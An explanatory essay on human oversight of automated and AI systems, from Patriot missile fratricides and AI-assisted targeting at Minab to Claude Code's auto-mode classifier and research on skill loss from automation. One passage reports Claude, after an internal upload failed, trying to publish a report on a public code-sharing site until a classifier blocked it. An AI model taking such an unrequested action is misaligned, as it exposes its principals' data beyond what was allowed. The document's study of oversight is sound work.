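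The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They followed their rules and fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. The British inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its path was changing. But the US Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reports that the US military found no negligence.

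Commanders then added a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. On April 2, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. The check failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that the order would cause a launcher to fire.

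The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of them against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know the error rate per engagement, which can be high even when the system shoots down a tiny share of friendly flights, if real enemies are rare.

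Automation bias was therefore both a habit of the crews and something the Army had taught them. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but crews didn't learn this in training. US policy already required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, people considered this requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

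Restoring human control also weakened the defense against ballistic missiles. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more of them. Until then, Patriot had been good at stopping them, and the Defense Science Board found that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended more operator control, but against the fastest threats a commander may have to choose between trusting the machine and having no defense.

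### Maven and the school in Minab

Officers choosing targets for an air campaign usually have more time than a Patriot crew, unless their commanders want to strike many targets at once. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and select targets. Such technology lets the military target more things, and much faster, than in earlier wars, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

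On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, puts the toll at 157 or more, most of them children. The Intercept (2026), citing two US officials, reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had blamed an American "targeting error". Satellite images show that the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were part of the same compound in 2013 and that a fence separated them by 2016, which could explain the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN, says that analysts hadn't managed to update all the target information before the strikes.

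The government has confirmed very little of this. In July, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although Egypt Independent reports that investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. That month, members of Congress demanded that the findings be published, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

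Investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame for a strike on an Iranian school, The New York Times reported in March, but unnamed sources disagree about the answer. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's review, which was still unreleased. These officials listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, so the headline, which blames only AI, goes further than they did. Sources who spoke to Semafor blame people. Semafor adds that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the military had identified the base in this case long before.

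Both sets of sources could be right. People may have entered the base in a database years earlier and failed to correct the entry, with no AI involved. Software that lets staff process far more targets could then leave them less time to notice old mistakes.

### How much time a thousand targets leaves

Suppose that a military strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once. Suppose also that two officers review each target separately and that every officer spends half their time on duty reviewing. These figures and the staffing levels below are invented.

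| Officers on duty around the clock | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| **5** | 1.8 |
| **20** | 7.2 |
| **100** | 36 |

In a real war the time per target could be much longer, because planners may have reviewed many of the targets months before the fighting began. An early review would help with a target that rarely changes, such as a bridge, but it can't catch changes that come after it. A late check needn't take long. Semafor cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so seven minutes might have been enough if someone had been assigned to check.

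### The military's case

The military says that people make the final decision, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In February a Pentagon spokesman said that the Pentagon did not want AI for weapons that "operate without human involvement". These are claims about formal authority, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had.

Speed is a better argument for using AI in targeting. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and finding it sooner can save the people its missiles would have hit. The argument is weaker for a base that has been in the same place for over a decade, though commanders have a reason to hit many fixed targets at once before the enemy can react.

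Supporters also say that these systems are more accurate than people, since software can compare more images than a tired analyst can. The published figures don't support this. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a system could correctly identify a building and still rely on an old record of who uses it. Software that compared every old entry with recent images might have flagged the fence in Minab, so better AI could prevent some mistakes of this kind.

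### Whether a supplier can refuse

The Pentagon's contracts for Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

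Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. It accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. One official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to request exceptions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had no objection to it. Commanders can't safely plan around a product if its supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case from outside the government.

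Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Anthropic gave this as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, at a hearing in May, treated it as a reason for the government to worry about relying on Claude.

The courts have split, partly because they applied different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

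In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes each new version through training. The judges said the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

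Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, but the designation remains in effect until a court rules otherwise.

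The case is discouraging because it shows that a supplier can withhold its own model but can't stop a customer from giving the decision to another company's model. The limits existed only in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the military used Claude. A company could train a model to refuse certain requests, but the military tests each version before using it and could reject that one. On the appeals court's reading, such training might also be grounds for excluding the company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

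Anthropic's limits also covered only part of the problem. They ruled out autonomous warfare, but Maven suggests targets for officers to approve. If those officers approve nearly everything without checking, the system in effect chooses the targets, and its use may still comply with Anthropic's terms.

### How to tell whether officers decide

Hawley's standard, from his work on Patriot, is that soldiers must make the final firing decision, and that uncritically accepting the system's advice doesn't count. To apply it to Maven, an inspector would need records of how long each review took, what the officer looked at besides the recommendation, and whether she rejected or delayed the strike. Comparing quiet days with busy ones would also help. If officers rejected 8% of similar targets when they had half an hour for each but only 1% when they had three minutes, they were probably approving some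 targets they would have rejected with more time.

Exercises could test this more directly. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. A targeting staff could practice at wartime speed on a list with a few bad entries, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and examiners could count how many the staff caught. The unpublished findings on Minab may show when somebody last checked the entry for the base, and whether anyone who doubted it on February 28 could have delayed the strike.

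## How much authority AI agents receive in practice

Outsiders can't check how often officers reject the targets Maven suggests. They know more about AI agents in ordinary offices, because the companies that sell agents record what their users approve and publish some of the results. Much of this evidence concerns programming, where people have used agents most.

An agent's abilities, its permissions and the work people actually leave to it are different things, and people often use a figure about one to argue about another. A newly hired accountant may know how to file the company's tax return but lack permission to do it, or she may have permission and still show the return to her manager first.

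### What agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It uses the results to calculate each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

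An AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, doesn't show which tasks it completes reliably and which it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth seems more trustworthy than the level. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by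 less than 10% under every variation tried. But if METR's figures for how long tasks take people were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons aren't equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to calculate that moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

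METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. In November METR added tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" on this task. Models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

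The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. Mazeika and colleagues give agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

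Employers who test agents on their own work tend to be less impressed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for the length of task AI can complete, known as its time horizon, with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the comparison uses estimates of METR's horizons rather than direct measurements, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

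All this affects how much authority an agent should get, but so do the effort needed to check its work and the harm a mistake would do.

### What the products permit

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to study 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. It grades each agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. At level 1, the user directs the work and makes the decisions. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and only an observer at level 5. The index includes only products that reach at least level 2, so it can't show how common agents are among AI products generally.

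Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next request. Agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 and 5. Someone who gives Perplexity's Comet a task can't easily steer it before it finishes.

Business platforms, on which companies build agents for their own use, have two ratings. The platform is at level 1 or 2 while an employee designs an agent with some help from the software, but once the agent is running, it often operates at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets an employee fill in a template and choose which actions need approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a customer's record changes can run without approval.

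Designing an agent and running it are different activities, so this is not quite a rise in one system's authority. An employee might decide that the company will refund any complaint under $50, and the agent then applies that one decision to thousands of customers she never hears about. Upstart's managers do much the same with loans. But a refund agent built on a language model also has to judge whether a rambling email is a complaint, so the employee has delegated that judgment too, perhaps without noticing.

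Stopping an agent is also harder on some products than on others. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others act by themselves and have no documented stop control, and on some business platforms a company can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. For many business agents, the public documents don't make clear whether anyone can monitor a single run. The researchers didn't test the products, so some of these controls may exist without being documented.

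### What users leave to the agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, it required the user's approval for each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code.

New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

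That reading is reasonable, but the figures are also consistent with a less reassuring one. Users who approve each action can reject any step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they can only intervene by interrupting, and they still don't do so in 91% of turns. Some interruptions also aren't oversight. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing information or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

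The heaviest users may also have been more trusting from the start. The comparison covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day.

Most delegation was brief, with a median turn of around 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because they grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic thinks models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts these turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while granting that the two aren't directly comparable. The median is especially weak evidence that users are cautious, because a 45-second turn may just mean that the user asked for something small.

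Anthropic also analyzed nearly a million individual actions by other companies' agents built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't detect whether anyone reviewed the work later or whether an action was only a simulation. A person can also be involved in some way without having much control, as the Patriot crews showed.

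### From human approval to an automated check

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August 14, 2026, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would no longer ask users to approve each action unless they had chosen otherwise. An automated classifier instead checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. The new mode was optional at first for large corporate customers.

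Anthropic's main argument was that people had mostly stopped reading the requests. Users approved 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, nearly all the commands may have been harmless. The settings people had chosen are better evidence. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off. For people who worked that way, accepting the new default added a check.

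Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, supposedly for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

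Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that a person would add little to the classifier. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Real users might add even less, because they would know that the classifier had already approved the command. If a reviewer catches one error in 20, approving every command by hand would be worth the effort only where a mistake would be disastrous.

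The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is enough time for the same decline to occur.

Anthropic, which designed the study and chose the comparison, sells Claude Code and gains if customers can leave the agent running for hours. The setting was also artificial, and it's hard to say which way that pushed the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which would make them careless, but they knew that someone was judging their work, which would make them careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

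The study also compared the classifier with a particularly bad form of human review, in which people approve one mostly harmless command after another. People might do much better if they saw only the few commands that the classifier flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this. Auto mode does something like this when Claude asks the user about a blocked action, but not when Claude finds another way to proceed by itself.

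Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm. The experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

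### Judging plans instead of commands

Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before it starts. A plan usually comes once and concerns something the programmer cares about, such as whether to rewrite the login page or only patch it. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than most. Rejecting a plan shows that a user is using the software's advice to make her own decision. It doesn't show that she would have spotted a danger, since she may simply have preferred another approach.

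So the new default seems to have removed very little human judgment from individual commands, because there was little to begin with, and people still seem to judge the plans. People also judge the finished work. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight, and staff review the code changes in the morning. This resembles the looser form of control that Narayanan and Kapoor defend.

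A plan can't cover everything that comes up, though. Once, inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which nobody would have put in a plan. The classifier blocked the attempt. But whether the report became public depended on the classifier, because reviewing the finished work in the morning would have been too late to prevent publication.

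The limits therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic wrote most of them. Users can add rules that forbid certain actions outright, and companies can switch auto mode off, but it is uncertain how many will. Many people changed the old default because it annoyed them. The new one rarely interrupts anyone, so users have much less reason to open the settings, and some authority has probably passed from them to Anthropic as well as to the software.

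In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, but its published data covered only programming. Almost anyone can see that a command to delete a database is dangerous, but an email accepting a supplier's price looks ordinary even if the price is more than the user wanted to pay. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

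### Research at AI companies

Anthropic has also delegated part of its own research to Claude. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing, but that is weaker evidence of delegated authority, because an engineer who specifies and reviews a program may make every important decision about it without writing any of the code.

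Outside evidence is mostly about speed. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's results, reporting that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

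Faster research doesn't show who is making the decisions, because a team could double its pace whether the AI chooses the experiments or only runs those the team has chosen. METR (2026) also judged it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Together with the poor reception of the AI-designed tests, this suggests that when Claude leads a piece of work, a person has usually decided beforehand what the work is for. Anthropic could settle this by publishing examples of projects it counts as led by Claude, with a record of who chose the research question and who decided when to stop.

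### Experiments, reversals and simpler systems

Outside the AI companies, delegation looks more uneven. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025. In it, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23% said they were expanding an agent's use beyond a trial. The survey predates today's models, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Companies may also have counted products that were hardly agents. The research firm Gartner complained that year that many vendors were relabeling ordinary chatbots and automation software as agents.

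Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor risk control. Some companies have already reversed decisions involving simpler systems. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls to its staff. The union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were helping to answer the phones. Within weeks the bank canceled the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed.

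The companies that sell agents have sometimes advised against using them. In *Building Effective Agents*, a guide from December 2024, Anthropic recommended that developers find the simplest solution that works, and said this might mean not building an agent at all. It contrasted agents, in which the model directs its own steps, with workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the steps in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) similarly suggested fixed rules for jobs that don't need an agent's judgment. This advice carries some weight because it went against the companies' commercial interest, at least in the short run, but it predates the models that now do well on the Remote Labor Index. Some jobs, such as copying totals from invoices into a spreadsheet, still don't need a system that can choose its own actions. As agents get cheaper and more reliable, though, fewer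 developers may ask whether a job needs one.

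## Whether people can take decisions back after relying on AI

A Claude Code user who has to go back to approving actions by hand may not have looked closely at a command for weeks. Factories and airlines faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard to avoid.

Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over if it fails. But people need to use a skill to keep it. An experienced operator changes the output of an industrial process with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only been watching may become a novice again. When she has to take over, something has already gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than usual.

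An operator who has to take over from an automated system will also know less about what the plant is doing than one who ran it by hand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant, whereas somebody responding to an alarm has to act on very little information. Telling operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this, since even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can do that without noticing what the numbers are.

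Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that operators had learned by running plants manually and that later generations would not have.

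### Competence, reliance and transparency

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, David Krakauer (2026) modeled worries of this kind mathematically. The model tracks two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence is how well a person would do the task if someone took the tool away, and reliance is the share of steps she hands to the tool. A third number, transparency, is the fraction of the tool's workings she could reconstruct mentally. A map is very transparent because a traveler can learn the layout of a town from it, whereas satellite navigation is not, because it announces the next turn without showing how it chose the route.

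The first equation describes how competence changes. A person learns from the steps she does herself, but more slowly as she approaches a ceiling, which Krakauer sets equal to the tool's transparency. She forgets through the steps she hands over, and loses more when she has more to lose. If c is competence, x reliance, τ transparency, r the rate of learning and μ the rate of decay, competence changes at the rate

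r(1 − x)(τ − c) − μxc.

Suppose her reliance stays fixed. Her competence settles where learning and forgetting balance, so r(1 − x)(τ − c) = μxc, which gives

c = r(1 − x)τ / [r(1 − x) + μx].

If learning and decay are equally fast, so that r = μ, this becomes

c = τ(1 − x).

Krakauer estimates a map's transparency at 0.93 and satellite navigation's at 0.25. Someone who hands over half the steps would therefore end up with a competence of about 0.47 using the map, but only 0.13 using satellite navigation.

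In practice reliance also changes, as the second equation describes. Reliance rises when the tool is available and the person's competence is low. It falls when the tool is unavailable, and people also drop tools at a slow, constant rate.

### Why cutting back may not be enough

Together the two equations create a feedback loop. A person who is losing competence is more tempted to use the tool, so she practices less and loses more, while a competent person feels little temptation and keeps practicing. With Krakauer's standard settings, a fully transparent tool, and availability at 60% of its maximum, a user can settle at a competence of 0.99, handing over about 1% of the steps, or at 0.19, handing over about 78%. The outcome depends on how skilled she was when she got the tool and how much she relied on it at first.

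In the model, once the tool's availability rises above about 87%, the competent state disappears and even an expert becomes dependent. Reducing availability to 60% doesn't undo this, because she is still strongly tempted to use the tool whenever it is there, and she does too few steps herself to rebuild her skill. She recovers only once availability falls below about 38%, and even then only as fast as she can relearn.

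This trap depends on how sharply the temptation rises. With Krakauer's settings, it rises from 8% to 92% of its maximum as competence falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If it rose only from 31% to 69% over that range, the same equations would have just one steady state at any level of availability, and cutting access would gradually restore skill. A hospital therefore can't tell from the model alone whether its doctors would be trapped or would slowly recover.

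Krakauer also concludes that a sufficiently opaque tool destroys competence in everyone, however skilled. This conclusion is partly built into his model, which caps a person's competence at the tool's transparency. An expert whose tool has a transparency of 0.25 would end up with a competence of 0.25 even if she did every step herself. That seems wrong, because a taxi driver who ignores her satellite navigation can keep learning the streets by driving them, and chess players train with engines whose calculations nobody can follow, yet play well without them. Krakauer says he models only people who always work with tools, so his model can't be used to predict how well someone would recover after giving the tool up.

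### When the tool picks the goal

Krakauer extends the argument from skills to goals. For example, a couple who don't know what sort of house they want will probably finish sooner if an AI system also chooses the criteria, provided it remembers more listings, compares them at least as well and is better at working out what would suit them. In Krakauer's model, the choice of goal goes to whichever party would get there fastest, so it passes to the AI, and the couple end up carrying out its plan. Krakauer thinks this is hard to reverse, because to take the role back, they would have to rebuild in their own heads a model far too large to fit.

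The conclusion follows only if people let whoever decides fastest choose the goals, and the couple may prefer to take longer and choose for themselves. They also don't need to know as much as the AI to overrule it, just as a patient can refuse an operation she doesn't understand. But a patient who understands very little may struggle to think of any goal other than the one her doctor suggested, so the right to refuse may give her little real authority.

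### How strong Krakauer thinks the evidence is

Krakauer grades the evidence for each part of the model and rates it as strong for the claims that competence depends on practice, that unused skills decay, that people hand over more when a tool is available, and that relying on a tool once makes people rely on it more. For decay, he uses a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 studies. From its trend, he calculates that half of the eventual loss in cognitive skills occurs within about 48 days without use, compared with 106 days for physical skills.

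There is only moderate, correlational evidence for the two stable states and for the claim that people become less capable without a tool as they become more capable with it. Krakauer's table of evidence has no entry for the transfer of goals. Oddly, he grades as "strong" the evidence that prior learning determines how much access to a tool a person can withstand, although in his model that threshold varies with prior learning only because there are two stable states. Good evidence for parts of the model doesn't establish that the trap exists. Krakauer proposes testing this directly by raising people's access to a tool until they lose a skill, then lowering it to see when the skill returns.

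### Pilots and doctors

Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots flew a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, though only two said they even sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer turned off. They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Seven misjudged where they would have to break off the landing, and only one made no significant navigation errors. This fits Krakauer's estimate that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Bainbridge had expected both kinds to fade. But the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost because of it.

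Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, tested 24 pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration, 16 of whom had not flown for six months to two years. Knowledge of the automation seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Those 16 pilots had stopped flying altogether, so this is evidence about not using a skill rather than about relying on automation. But it suggests that someone who returns to a job after a long break may have trouble both supervising the machine and doing its work themselves.

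The most widely reported medical evidence comes from Poland, where four clinics introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall, so the real change could be fairly small or very large.

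*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for the patients' age and sex, but the clinics might also have become busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the research, suspected overreliance. A doctor who is used to a machine pointing out growths may simply look less carefully without it. She could perhaps correct that within days, whereas a lost ability to recognize growths would take much longer to rebuild. The clinics could find out which it was by withdrawing the AI for several months and keeping track of how often doctors find growths.

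### Programmers and students

Pilots and doctors learned their skills before they had automation, but newcomers may never acquire them, which was Bainbridge's worry about later generations. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill people most need for checking an AI's code. The assisted group also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

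How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Programmers who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%, while those who left the writing or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the more eager learners may have chosen the better ones. Krakauer cites this work as an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, but it was an experiment on 52 people, which is much weaker evidence.

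School mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice, but then scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. A version designed as a tutor largely prevented this harm.

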